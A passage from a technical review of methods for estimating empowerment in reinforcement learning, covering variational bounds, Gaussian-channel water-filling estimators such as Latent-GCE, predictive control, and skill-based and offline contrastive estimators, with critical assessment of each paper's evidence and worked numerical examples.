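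The published equations don't explain the peak in the one-step map. A torque u changes the next angular velocity by 0.15u at every angle and speed, so after one step the results of different torques are equally far apart whether the pendulum is hanging or upright. If the noise is the same everywhere, the exact one-step empowerment should be too, except perhaps at the simulator's speed limit. The equations contain no noise at all, which would make the empowerment infinite. An upright pendulum does amplify small disturbances, but only over several steps. The peak could come from noise that the paper doesn't describe, or from q approximating the planning distribution better in some states than in others. A comparison with exact values would have settled this, but Karl and colleagues did not make one.

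The single ball is a clearer case because the action is added directly to the ball's position and a wall absorbs any push into it, so one-step empowerment really is lower at the walls. A deep variational Bayes filter learned these dynamics from the ball's two coordinates. Under random actions the ball tended to get stuck at the walls, while the trained policy moved it towards the middle. Once the ball could not reach a wall within the planning horizon, the policy did not favour any position, as the theory predicts.

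With four balls, each ball observed its own position and velocity and 40 distances from a simulated laser rangefinder. The balls shared one learned transition model, but each ran its own filter and chose its own actions. They avoided the walls and kept closer together than under random control, yet were less likely to collide. Karl and colleagues attribute the closeness partly to the walls, since balls that all avoid them end up nearer to one another. Their second reason is that when another ball is near, the distance readings change more as a ball moves, so its actions have more visible effects. The sensor plausibly contributes, since 40 of the 44 observed numbers are distances, but no experiment separated its effect from that of the walls. Replacing the rangefinder with the other balls' coordinates could have done so.

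The two-legged robot is a standard test for reinforcement learning. Its usual reward adds points for forward movement and subtracts them for falling, tilting the head and using too much torque. Karl and colleagues removed that reward and trained the robot only to maximize empowerment, using dynamics learned from 24 sensor readings. The robot learned to balance. A fallen robot can still wave its legs but affects little else, so its empowerment is low. The evidence is a sequence of snapshots, with no measurement of how long the robot stayed up or how often it fell.

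In all three experiments with learned dynamics, the evidence for the estimates is that the policies behave sensibly. None compares the estimates with a known empowerment value, and a policy can behave sensibly with badly wrong estimates as long as the best states still rank highest. Mohamed and Rezende checked the bound against exact values, but without a learned transition model, so neither paper makes that check with a learned model. Karl and colleagues could have come close by training a filter on the pendulum and comparing the result with the known dynamics.

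The experiments also provide little evidence that empowerment is preserved when a network compresses its observations, especially from thousands of pixels to a few numbers. None of the environments used camera images, and only the four-ball model had a latent state smaller than the observation. The latent state had 32 dimensions for a ball with a two-number observation, and 64 for a robot with 24 sensor readings. A large latent state can still be useful because it can hold speeds or other information from earlier observations.

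The approach was also slow to spread to harder problems. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit both papers with early demonstrations in simple settings, but write that no stable method had yet built on them and scaled to large environments. They had a reason to stress this gap, because they were introducing a method to fill it.

### Adding up single steps or looking further ahead

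The policy maximises the sum of one-step empowerment along its path, which is not the same as n-step empowerment. For example, an agent in the centre of a three-by-three grid room has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits, the same as on an open plain. It can keep that value indefinitely by staying put, so leaving the room for the plain would not increase the sum. But its five-step empowerment is only 3.17 bits in the room, where it can reach just nine cells, compared with 5.93 bits on the plain.

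Karl and colleagues compared n-step empowerment with summed one-step empowerment in two of their environments. For n-step empowerment, the source outputs a sequence of actions, and q has to recover the sequence from the first and last states, one action at a time, with each prediction depending on the previous action. With the single ball, a policy trained on 10-step empowerment and another trained on summed one-step values led the ball to spend its time in very similar places. For the pendulum, the maps of 5-step and summed one-step empowerment both peaked at the upright position, and in both the values rose steadily along a path towards it.

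These comparisons rely on plots, without any measure of agreement. They also come from environments where the two objectives are likely to agree, because an empty box has no small rooms and the pendulum has one position that stands out. It would be risky to assume that they also agree in a building with corridors and doors. The summed version has a practical advantage because changing T only requires retraining π, whereas a longer n-step horizon requires a new q that can recover longer sequences.

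### A similar model with a different objective

*Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used a deep variational Bayes filter for an almost opposite kind of motivation, training agents to minimise the entropy of the latent states they visit. At each step the filter provides a belief, a probability distribution over the current latent state. The reward is higher when this belief is close to the average belief so far in the episode, so the agent has to find out where things are and then stop them from changing. Unlike Karl and colleagues, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues did not send the policy's gradients into the model. They trained the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

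In one environment, an agent that could see only a small area around it shared a building with moving particles. It could stop a particle permanently by tagging it. Agents trained with the new objective sought out and tagged the particles. In two 3D environments, they captured a bouncing box and shot approaching monsters. Rhinehart and colleagues also tried the empowerment estimator of Zhao and colleagues. Agents trained with that estimator looked at the particles and the box somewhat more often than random agents did, but did not bring either under control.

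Rhinehart and colleagues regard this as a failure of empowerment, which they describe as control over future observations rather than over the underlying state. That criticism applies less when the estimate's outcome is a latent state that includes objects out of view. A simpler explanation for the particles is that tagging one removes the agent's choice of whether that particle stops or keeps moving. An agent that perfectly maximised its empowerment might therefore stay close to the particles and leave them untagged.

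## Treating the latent dynamics as a Gaussian channel

The tightness of the variational bound depends on how well a network recovers actions from their results. No such network is needed when the later state is a matrix times the actions, plus Gaussian noise, because a formula then gives the capacity exactly. Few systems fit this description for every action, but many come close when the actions are small, and an encoder can be trained to find a latent space where the fit is better.

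### Capacity from singular values

Let a be a whole sequence of actions stacked into one vector, and z′ the latent state at the end of it. The channel is

z′ = k(z) + G(z) a + η,

where k(z) is where the agent would end up if it did nothing and η is Gaussian noise. Each entry of the matrix G(z) is the change in one latent coordinate per unit of one action. The term k(z) shifts every outcome by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the mutual information. G(z) does, and because it varies with z, so does empowerment.

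Like the variational bound, this method needs a limit on the actions. The usual choice is a power limit, which means the average squared length of a cannot exceed P, though P need not be power in the physical sense. Under this limit the best source distribution is Gaussian, so the only remaining choice is how widely to vary the actions in each direction.

A singular value decomposition of G(z) makes that choice easy. It finds perpendicular directions in the space of actions, each of which moves the latent state along a direction of its own, perpendicular to the others. The singular value σᵢ is the distance moved per unit of action. If the noise has variance N in every direction, each direction behaves as a separate channel, and

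C(z) = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢ² pᵢ / N), with pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ ≤ P,

where pᵢ is the power given to direction i. The best allocation is

pᵢ = max(μ − N/σᵢ², 0),

with μ set so that the powers add up to P. Engineers call this water-filling. One can picture a tank with an uneven floor, whose height in section i is N/σᵢ². Water collects in the deepest section first and reaches the others only as the level μ rises.

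Suppose the singular values are 2 and 0.5, with noise variance N = 1 and total power P = 1. The floors, N/σ², are then 0.25 and 4. Putting all the power into the first direction raises the water level there to 1.25, which is below 4, so the second direction gets none. The capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 4) = 1.16 bits. The second direction would get some power only if P exceeded 3.75.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, introduced this way of calculating empowerment for systems with known dynamics. They took the method from radio engineering, where Telatar, in *Capacity of Multi-antenna Gaussian Channels*, had derived formulas for links with several transmitting and receiving antennas. Both Salge et al. and Zhao and colleagues, whose estimator is the main subject of this section, write σᵢ in the formula where it should be σᵢ². The square is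 needed because an action with power (variance) p, passed through a gain of σ, produces an effect with variance σ²p. The formula in *Secure Identification for Gaussian Channels and Identification for Multi-Antenna Gaussian Channels* (2020) and the water-filling rule in *Integrated Sensing and Communications* (2026) both include the square.

Omitting the square could change which states rank as most empowered. With N = P = 1 again, the correct formula gives 1.62 bits for a state with singular values 2.9 and 0.1, and 1.58 bits for a state with singular values 2 and 2, so the first state is slightly more empowered. Without the square, the values are 0.98 and 1.00, and the order reverses. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since code that computes the capacity from G(z)G(z)ᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values, would give the correct capacity.

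Real noise is rarely the same in every direction. Salge and colleagues handle this by dividing each output by the standard deviation of its noise, which gives every output unit noise. The capacity stays the same because rescaling an output doesn't change its mutual information with the actions. If the noise in different coordinates is correlated, one first rotates the coordinates to remove the correlation. The capacity therefore depends on the singular values of G(z) after any rotation and rescaling. If actions affect a direction that has no noise, the capacity is infinite.

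### The matrix for a known system

Salge and colleagues tried the method on a pendulum with known equations. They had to look at least three time steps ahead, because with fewer steps G is the same in every state and so is the empowerment. This supports the earlier doubt about the peak in Karl and colleagues' one-step pendulum map.

Up to a constant factor, the three-step matrix for a pendulum at rest at the top or bottom has the row (2Δt, Δt, 0) for the final angle and the row (1 ± Δt²g/l, 1, 1) for the final speed, where Δt is the length of a step, g is gravity and l is the pendulum's length. The sign is plus at the top, where gravity amplifies an early push, and minus at the bottom, where gravity opposes it.

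With a one-metre pendulum and steps of 0.3 seconds, the singular values are about 2.43 and 0.28 at the top, and 1.45 and 0.61 at the bottom. If N = P = 1, the capacity is 1.40 bits at the top and 0.82 at the bottom, as one would expect from other work on pendulums. If P is raised to 100, the order reverses, with 5.25 bits at the top and 5.50 at the bottom. This happens because only the largest singular value matters at low power, while both contribute at high power, and the two values at the bottom have the larger product.

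Salge and colleagues found this inversion in their own maps. As they raised the power, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and their controller left the pendulum there. They suspect the effect is partly real. A pendulum with a strong motor can reach any position without a careful swing-up, so starting from the top is less of an advantage.

The main advantage of the method was speed: computing a full map more than two steps ahead took days with the older sampling methods and less than a second with singular values. It was weakest at handling contact, because a collision abruptly changes the effect of an action. Salge and colleagues warn that the error of a linear approximation can then become uncontrollably large. In the grid experiment described earlier, for example, being able to push a box raised an agent's empowerment, but a matrix of local derivatives doesn't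 account for the box if small movements don't reach it.

They also estimated the matrix from data by simulating 625 action sequences from each starting state and fitting a linear regression. With actions on a regular grid, the map closely resembled the one from the equations. With random actions, the map was noisy, and a controller that used it usually failed to hold the pendulum at the top.

If the dynamics are differentiable, the chain rule gives the matrix without regression. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) follow the path the system would take with no action and multiply the derivatives along it to find how much a small push at each step would change later states. The approximation requires weak actions, which they argue is the interesting case because a strong motor can force a solution. Their capacity formula also omits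 the square. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the same approach and adds a sensor matrix C that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control, so the channel becomes CG.

The same calculation would work in a deep variational Bayes filter with locally linear transitions, z_{t+1} = F_t z_t + B_t a_t + C_t w_t. For two steps, G consists of the blocks F_{t+1}B_t and B_{t+1}, and the learned matrices C_t and C_{t+1} scale the noise. Karl and colleagues instead used the variational bound, which also works when transitions are far from linear.

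### Learning the channel: Latent-GCE

Zhao and colleagues replaced the known equations and the separate regressions with a network that outputs G for any state. They call the method Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment, or Latent-GCE, and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. The model is

f(s_{t+H}) ≈ G(f(s_t)) · g(a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}),

where s is an observation, H is the horizon, f encodes observations and g encodes whole action sequences. Unlike a DVBF, the model doesn't pass through the states in between. It goes from the starting state to the state H steps later in a single matrix multiplication, so prediction errors cannot build up from one step to the next. But each horizon needs its own trained model.

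Both encoders belong to autoencoders, meaning that each has a decoder that tries to recover the original input. Training minimises the sum of three average squared errors:

1. the difference between each observation and its reconstruction;
2. the difference between each action sequence and its reconstruction;
3. the difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the state the agent actually reached.

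The third term makes the latent dynamics as nearly linear in the encoded actions as the networks can manage. The first two prevent collapse.

The full algorithm alternates between training the model and updating the behaviour policy. In each round, the current policy acts in the environment to collect triples of a state, the next H actions and the resulting state. The algorithm trains the networks on these triples, then computes G for each visited state, finds its singular values and applies water-filling. The resulting capacity is the reward for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which updates the policy. In the pendulum experiment, the empowerment map settled within about 200,000 environment steps, and the policy within about a million.

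Water-filling finds the source distribution, so there is no source network or approximate planning distribution to train. The environment doesn't have to be differentiable either. But the triples come from the behaviour policy, so when the policy never takes an action in a given state, G has to extrapolate that action's effect from other states.

### How the estimators compared

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent-GCE with two variational methods, one by Mohamed and Rezende and the other by Karl and colleagues. Policies trained on any of the three estimates moved a ball to the centre of a box, but only those trained on the Latent-GCE estimate consistently brought a pendulum to rest at the top.

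Zhao and colleagues also compared the estimators' empowerment maps. For the ball, all the estimators gave the right pattern, with high values in the middle and low values near the walls. For the pendulum, Latent-GCE and the method of Karl and colleagues both produced maps similar to an analytical one, though Zhao and colleagues describe the Latent-GCE map as smoother and more discerning. The maps from Mohamed and Rezende's method and from two skill-discovery methods did not resemble the analytical one.

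This comparison favours Latent-GCE because the analytical reference map makes the same assumptions. The map is computed from the three-step matrix of Salge and colleagues, linearised around zero action with Gaussian noise added, so it only approximates the pendulum's empowerment. A variational method run with different noise and action limits estimates a different quantity. Zhao and colleagues also normalised the maps before plotting them, so the comparison tests the shape of each map but not its values in bits.

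It is surprising that Karl and colleagues' method did not balance the pendulum consistently, since it swung the pendulum up reliably in their own experiment. Zhao and colleagues describe the variational methods as supplying a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, so Zhao and colleagues' version may have lacked the gradients through the simulator that Karl and colleagues used. If so, the result reflects learning without a differentiable model and is weak evidence about the bound itself.

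Zhao and colleagues also tested stability by training each estimator with 10 random seeds and calculating the relative standard deviation of the average empowerment, which is the standard deviation across runs divided by their mean. Latent-GCE reached a low value sooner than the other methods and ended with the lowest. Consistency between runs is useful in a reward signal, but an estimator can be wrong by the same amount every time. The measure also favours estimators with large outputs, since a standard deviation of 0.1 bits is 20% of a mean of 0.5 bits but only 2% of a mean of 5 bits.

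In the classic control tasks where the agent observed the state directly, Zhao and colleagues set both encoders to the identity, so the latent state was the observation itself. Only two of their experiments test the method with learned encoders. In one, the agent saw a pendulum through pairs of 64 by 64 pixel images, which made its speed visible. Starting from the upright position, the model predicted the outcomes of several action sequences, and the decoded predictions matched the real images. The empowerment map was close to the analytical one, and the policy swung the pendulum up and balanced it. Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to give the upright position a high value. Zhao and colleagues' result is better evidence than Karl and colleagues' experiments that empowerment estimates can remain accurate when thousands of pixels are compressed into a latent state. But the experiment used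 only one pendulum on a plain background, where the agent controlled nearly everything that changed in the image.

The other experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a horizon of 64 steps. The trained policy kept the torso at standing height throughout 200-step episodes, while a random policy always fell. Zhao and colleagues did not report results for the variational methods on this task.

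They also combined empowerment with an ordinary goal. A ball had to get from one half of a box to the other, through either a narrow tunnel near the goal or a wider one further away. Empowerment was lower inside a tunnel because the walls blocked some movements and five steps weren't enough to get out. As the weight on empowerment increased, the trained agent increasingly preferred the longer route through the wider tunnel.

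### When the estimate is unbiased

Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, in contrast to variational lower bounds. It does avoid one source of bias in those bounds, a poorly fitted planning distribution, because water-filling solves the maximisation exactly. But it finds the capacity of the fitted channel, which equals that of the latent channel only if the later latent state is linear in the encoded actions, the noise is Gaussian with the assumed size, and the power limit matches what the agent can do.

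Suppose a swing door opens whichever way a person pushes it and stays closed if they don't push. With actions of −1, 0 and 1, the outcomes are open, closed and open, so the person has one bit of empowerment. A linear fit to evenly mixed actions has a slope of zero, because pushing either way has the same effect, so the calculated capacity is also zero. A learned action encoder could fix this by including the strength of the push, regardless of direction, among its outputs. Most of the comparisons above use identity encoders, which can't correct the error.

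With an action encoder, water-filling assumes a Gaussian distribution over codes, but some codes may not correspond to any action sequence the agent can perform. The calculated capacity then includes influence the agent doesn't have. Even without an encoder, a power limit describes a motor poorly, because a motor has a maximum torque, not a maximum average squared torque. Salge and colleagues made this point in their review and said they knew of no direct method for computing the capacity with hard limits on each action.

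The estimate would be statistically biased even if the channel were truly linear and Gaussian. In a state where actions have no effect, the true G is zero, and any error in the learned G makes some singular value positive. Errors in such states can therefore only raise the estimate, so they don't cancel on average.

### The scale of the latent space

Zhao and colleagues minimise a loss that contains squared errors but no noise variance, and their capacity formula sets the noise variance to 1. The calculated empowerment therefore depends on the units of the latent space.

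In the earlier example, singular values of 2 and 0.5 with unit noise and a total power of 1 gave a capacity of 1.16 bits. Suppose we multiply every latent coordinate by 10 and have the decoder divide its input by 10. The model describes the same dynamics, but the singular values are now 20 and 5. If we still assume unit noise, the water-filling floors drop to 0.0025 and 0.04, the two directions receive powers of 0.519 and 0.481, and the capacity rises to 5.70 bits, even though the agent has gained no influence. A correct calculation would also multiply the standard deviation of the noise by 10, and the capacity would still be 1.16 bits.

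Judging from the published loss, training does not fix the scale of the latent states, but Zhao and colleagues do not report this result. Multiplying the latent states by a factor c, and adjusting the decoder and G to match, leaves the reconstruction errors unchanged but multiplies the squared prediction error by c². Unless prediction is perfect, shrinking the latent space can always lower the loss a little. The final scale then depends on things like the initial weights, the learning rate and the flexibility of the decoder. The scale of the action code is even less constrained. Doubling the code and halving G leaves all three loss terms unchanged, but it halves every singular value while P stays the same.

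Multiplying the latent space by 10 has exactly the same effect on the formula as multiplying P by 100. For the one-metre pendulum, that change moved the higher empowerment from the top to the bottom. This matters to a policy that seeks high empowerment, whereas adding the same number of bits everywhere would not. Two models with equally accurate predictions could therefore differ in whether they favour a standing or a hanging pendulum. Salge and colleagues could attribute this inversion to a stronger motor, but with a learned latent space there may be no corresponding physical change.

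Setting the encoders to the identity removes the free scale but makes the answer depend on the units of measurement. Unit noise then means a standard deviation of one radian for an angle and one radian per second for an angular speed. If the angle were in degrees, unit noise would describe a sensor about 57 times as precise.

The remedy is to measure the noise in the same latent space as G. One could estimate the covariance of the prediction errors on held-out data, then rescale the outputs as Salge and colleagues do. If the latent space then grows tenfold, so do the errors, and the two changes cancel. A DVBF already learns a variance for its transitions, but this variance also includes the model's errors. In a simulation with no randomness, the prediction errors come entirely from the model. In that case, it would be better to choose a precision in physical units, such as a hundredth of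 a radian, and work out how much latent noise it implies in each state. The action code needs similar treatment, with P tied to the actions the agent can take.

### One distribution for probing and acting

So far, the source distribution and the behaviour policy have been separate. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, October 2026) combines them. Its method starts from given dynamics, so it does not have to learn a latent space or a transition model. The paper contributes a different way to choose actions once the Gaussian-channel calculation is possible.

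The earlier controllers linearise the dynamics around the path with zero action, compute empowerment and push the system in the direction in which empowerment rises fastest. G consists of first derivatives of the dynamics, so finding how empowerment changes from state to state requires second derivatives. These take a lot of computation and can be numerically unstable.

Chung and colleagues instead use model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first and then plans again. They centre the source distribution on the planned sequence and linearise around the path it produces. The controller samples many candidate plans and uses water-filling to find the best spread of actions around each. It then scores the candidates by empowerment and shifts its plan towards the better ones. This requires first derivatives to compute G but no derivatives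 of the empowerment itself.

Moving the centre of the source would change nothing in a channel that is linear everywhere, but in a nonlinear system it changes G, because a push can have more effect along one path than along another. The definition of empowerment doesn't require the source to be centred on doing nothing, so the new version searches a wider set of sources than the old one. The published score is ½ ln|Σ|, where Σ is the covariance of the final state including the added noise. Subtracting the same expression for the noise alone would give the mutual information, but that amount is constant, so it doesn't affect which plan scores highest.

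Chung and colleagues tested the controller on three pendulum tasks, each starting from the hanging position. The task reward was 1 when the pendulum was within 0.1 radians of upright and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the share of time spent in that range after the swing-up phase, averaged over 10 seeds. The table below covers four standard ways of sampling and updating plans. Each cell gives the success rate with empowerment alone, then with empowerment plus the task reward.

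| Planner | Single pendulum | Cart-pole | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50%, 95% | 22%, 79% | 0%, 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49%, 78% | 81%, 100% | 0%, 86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 59%, 100% | 76%, 99% | 3%, 46% |
| Path integral control | 23%, 93% | 24%, 60% | 0%, 0% |

With the task reward alone, every planner failed on every task, because a random plan almost never reaches the top and receives any reward. The combined score gave empowerment a weight of only 0.0001, so one extra step near the top outweighs any plausible difference in empowerment, and empowerment mainly guides the search while the target is still out of reach. The combined score worked well for the single pendulum and the cart-pole, in which a cart moves to balance a pole. It worked less well for the double pendulum, where two of the planners still failed. Empowerment alone almost never kept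 both links upright.

The Hopper experiment had no task reward. Chung and colleagues dropped the robot from a height and let it fall over. Their controller raised it into a crouch and held it there, while the earlier type of controller produced wildly varying empowerment values and failed to stabilise it. They give no success rate over repeated drops. The crouch surprised them because they had expected a straight leg to be more controllable. The Hopper that Zhao and colleagues trained stood at full height, but they used a learned channel and a different policy training method, so the two results don't show which posture has higher empowerment.

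Chung and colleagues found that performance was very sensitive to the planning horizon and that a longer horizon was not always better. Their method also needed many simulated paths per decision, more than a well-designed task reward would need. They suggest that harder problems may require estimators that drop the linear-Gaussian assumption. In principle, a differentiable latent model could replace their given dynamics, but the noise they add would have to match the scale of the latent space.

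## Estimating empowerment from learned representations without simulating futures

Mutual information depends only on how much more probable a future becomes once the action is known. A network can learn this probability ratio directly by comparing futures that followed an action with futures that didn't. This is an easier task than predicting what happens after each action, as a world model does, because the network doesn't have to generate future states.

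### From a classifier to a log-ratio

Suppose a recording contains an agent that took action a in state s and later reached state s⁺. One builds a training set in which half the triples (s, a, s⁺) are real, while in the other half a random state from the recordings replaces s⁺. A classifier then learns to tell them apart. The best possible classifier gives a triple the following probability of being real:

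C = p(s⁺ | s, a) / [ p(s⁺ | s, a) + p(s⁺) ].

The odds, C/(1 − C), are therefore p(s⁺ | s, a) / p(s⁺). A classifier network normally outputs the log of the odds, so training it to recognize real triples also trains it to compute the log of this ratio. The output is usually an inner product of two learned vectors, φ(s, a) and ψ(s⁺), and is large when s⁺ is much more likely after taking action a in state s than it is overall.

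Empowerment compares p(s⁺ | s, a) with p(s⁺ | s), not with the frequency of s⁺ in the whole dataset. A second classifier, which receives the state but not the action, learns log p(s⁺ | s) − log p(s⁺). Subtracting its output from the first cancels p(s⁺) and leaves

log [ p(s⁺ | s, a) / p(s⁺ | s) ],

whose average over actions and futures is I(A; S⁺ | s). For the unreliable switch, the log-ratio takes the same two values as the scores of the variational probes, so it has the same average, 0.53 bits.

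Many methods use a multiple-choice version called InfoNCE, in which the network has to pick the real future or action from a set of candidates. Adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change the choice, so training determines the scores only up to an offset that can vary between situations. An estimator has to remove this offset or rely on it being small.

### Skills, random future times and two kinds of empowerment

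Recent methods also change the channel's input and output. The input is a skill, z, which the agent selects at the start and keeps. A skill is a policy π(a | s, z) that chooses each action based on the current state, so a skill such as "go to the left door" can correct for a gust of wind, which a fixed sequence of actions can't do.

The output is the state after a random number of steps k, drawn with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the average is 99 steps, and about half the draws fall within the first 70. This geometric distribution avoids a sharp cut-off at one horizon and lets a method learn about distant futures from single steps.

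Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, define effective empowerment as the information that a given set of skills carries about the future,

E_eff(π, s) = I^π(Z; S⁺ | s),

with every skill equally likely. Potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve:

E_pot(s) = max over π of I^π(Z; S⁺ | s).

Practice can raise an agent's effective empowerment in a room, but the room's potential empowerment stays the same. No separate search for a source distribution is needed, because the policy can give several skills the same behaviour. With 50 skills in the grid corner, for instance, 17 could lead to one cell, 17 to another and 16 to the third, which is very close to the ideal of one third each.

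The main theorem of Ji and colleagues describes potential empowerment as a radius. Each way of behaving from s produces some distribution p over future states. One looks for a single forecast, q, that is as close as possible to all of them:

E_pot(s) = min over q of max over p of KL(p ‖ q).

In the grid corner, the best forecast gives each of the three reachable cells a probability of one third. A forecast that is certain of any one cell is log2 3 = 1.58 bits away from this best forecast. States with high potential empowerment are central in this sense, but they need not be at the centre of a floor plan. In one of their gridworlds, where a key unlocks extra areas, the trained agent collected the key before moving to the middle.

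They also ask whether empowerment prepares an agent for unknown tasks. If rewards are random and independent across a finite set of states, the expected reward of the best skill is at least roughly half the mutual information in nats, in suitable units. But this is only a lower bound, so a state with more empowerment can still have a lower expected reward. Suppose an agent in one state can reach either of two places with certainty, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. In another state, it can aim for any of three places, reaching its target 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, which gives it 0.66 bits. If each place has an independent standard normal reward, the expected reward after choosing the best target is 0.56 in the first state and 0.59 in the second, even though the second has less empowerment.

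In continuous spaces, high empowerment can bring almost no benefit for reward. An agent with a thousand skills that each move it to a different spot within the same millimetre has nearly 10 bits of empowerment if sensing is exact, but hardly any reward function would differ between those spots. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit for smooth rewards shrinks to zero. Their experiments are all in small gridworlds and similar toy problems, but a classifier trained on continuous states can have the same problem if it detects differences too small to matter.

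### Training skills to measure empowerment

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues turn these definitions into a method called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), which trains two policies. The behaviour policy moves the agent to a promising state, and then the agent follows a randomly chosen skill to find out how much it can do from there. In the robot experiments, the first phase lasts 100 steps and the second lasts 300.

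An InfoNCE classifier has to identify the skill from the starting state s₀ and a later state s⁺. Its score is

f = zᵀ[ φ(s⁺) − φ(s₀) ] / τ,

where z is a point on a unit sphere and τ = 0.1. A skill therefore scores well by moving the encoded state in its own direction. Subtracting the log of the average of exp f over random skills removes the arbitrary offset and gives an estimate of log p(z | s₀, s⁺)/p(z). By Bayes' rule this equals the log-ratio of future probabilities, so its average is a variational lower bound of the Barber and Agakov kind. SEE uses the score to reward the skills. The expected discounted score, averaged over eight random skills, then becomes the reward for the behaviour policy.

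To stop the classifier exploiting tiny movements, Ji and colleagues add noise to the states it receives during training. They also choose which variables count as the outcome:

| Environment | Outcome variables | What SEE's behaviour policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot in an arena | All 42 state variables | Go to the central region |
| AntSoccer, the same robot and a ball | Ball position | Go to the ball |
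| BuilderBench, a gripper and three cubes | Cube positions | Stay close to the cubes |
| Craftax-Classic, a survival and crafting game | 12 inventory features | Gather materials and make tools |

In Craftax-Classic, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external rewards. Restricting the outcome to the inventory probably helped, since many achievements involve collecting or making things.

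Mohamed and Rezende's method and Latent-GCE did much worse in the three robot environments. Neither moved the ant to the centre, and when Latent-GCE did reach the ball, it sometimes kicked it into a corner, where the ant should have less control over it. Ji and colleagues wrote much of the code for both methods themselves because no complete public versions existed, and they checked it by reproducing the earlier pendulum results. But both methods were at a disadvantage on tasks that require continual correction, because they measure the influence of fixed action sequences, 30 steps long for Mohamed and Rezende's method and 100 for Latent-GCE.

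Better behaviour also doesn't imply a better estimate. When Ji and colleagues left out the term that removes the offset, the Craftax agent unlocked more than 9 achievements, its highest count, even though its scores no longer estimated empowerment. A more flexible classifier gave higher empowerment estimates for the ant but worse behaviour.

In the default version for the robots, the classifier can also count information that was available before the interval began. It trains on pairs of states from anywhere along a skill's path, and halfway through "go left" the agent's position already reveals the skill. Classifying only from the true starting state avoids this. With that version the soccer and cube policies still worked, but the ant's classifier overfitted and its behaviour policy barely moved.

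### Estimating empowerment from recordings alone

SEE has to act in the world to find out what its skills do. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, use only existing recordings, which have no skill labels and may come from an unknown policy. Their method relies on a recursion for the probability of a future state under skill z:

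p^z(s⁺ | s, a) = (1 − γ) · 1[s⁺ = s] + γ · E[ p^z(s⁺ | s′) ].

The randomly timed future is either the current state, with probability 1 − γ, or a future that starts from the next state, s′. The state s′ comes from the recording, and the action after it comes from the skill's policy. Temporal-difference learning trains a network to make predictions consistent with this relation. The network can then combine steps from different recordings to predict where a skill would lead, even if no recorded agent followed it.

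The training futures are random states from the dataset and almost never match the current state, so the first term would hardly ever appear. Garg and colleagues therefore add a second loss with s⁺ set equal to s.

They model the log-probability of a future as a negative squared distance between two encodings,

log V^z(s⁺ | s) = −‖φ(s, z) − ψ(s⁺)‖² / d,

where d is the number of latent dimensions. Each skill's encoded futures then follow a Gaussian centred on φ(s, z), with variance d/2 in every direction. To estimate empowerment, one draws latent points from each skill's Gaussian and measures how well they identify the skill:

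Ê(s) = average of { log V^z(ψ | s) − log [ (1/K) Σ V^{z′}(ψ | s) ] },

where K is the number of skills and the sum runs over all of them.

In the experiments, K = 50 and d = 256, so each Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 11.3 in every direction. Two skills with centres 2 units apart would be almost indistinguishable, but at 60 units apart they would give nearly a full bit. The skill policy is trained to raise the estimate, with a penalty for deviating from the recorded actions.

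The Gaussian makes sampling easy but is a strong assumption. Sampled points may not correspond to any real state, and a single Gaussian poorly describes a skill whose outcomes fall into several separate clusters. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on OGBench, a set of recorded datasets for simulated mazes and robots. In an ant maze, estimated empowerment was highest at two corridor junctions and fell in dead ends. In another maze, it dropped at the entrances to teleporters with random exits. When an ant kicked a ball away, estimated empowerment fell sharply, then rose as the ant caught up with the ball. These patterns make sense, but Garg and colleagues judged the empowerment maps by eye because exact values can't be obtained in these environments. They could have checked the method numerically in a small discrete maze.

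They adapted four other estimators to recordings for comparison:

- The pair of classifiers described above gave a reasonable but noisy map.
- An InfoNCE version that drew alternative actions from a learned imitation of the recorded policy failed.
- The Donsker-Varadhan bound, an alternative to InfoNCE with no built-in maximum, gave virtually unbounded values.
- A method that invented skill labels for the recordings gave its maximum value almost everywhere.

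The first three measure how much a single recorded action reveals about the future, without searching for the best skills. Even a perfect estimate of that quantity could produce a different map, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test the estimators.

The penalty for deviating from the recorded actions also had a large effect. In one dataset, most recordings near the ball showed an ant dribbling it. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the map peaked at the ball, but with 0.01 it had low values there because every skill copied the dribbling. Garg and colleagues found that the weight had to fall within a range of roughly one order of magnitude. Someone with a new dataset and no idea what the map should look like would have trouble choosing the weight.

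They added a little noise to the actions so that skills with similar futures would overlap. Without noise, any 50 skills whose paths never meet would in theory give the same value, however close the paths were. Yet in the ant maze, the average estimate hardly changed when the noise varied by a factor of a thousand. The overlap may come mostly from the fixed width of the latent Gaussians, which would make the values in bits partly a product of the model.

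The estimate was still useful for exploration. Garg and colleagues gave a goal-seeking agent a bonus for actions on paths that reached a highly empowered state at any point, so the agent wasn't penalised for later leaving that state. This improved learning on five of nine task-dataset combinations and made little difference on the other four. They tried three bonus weights per combination and reported the best.

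### Language-model agents

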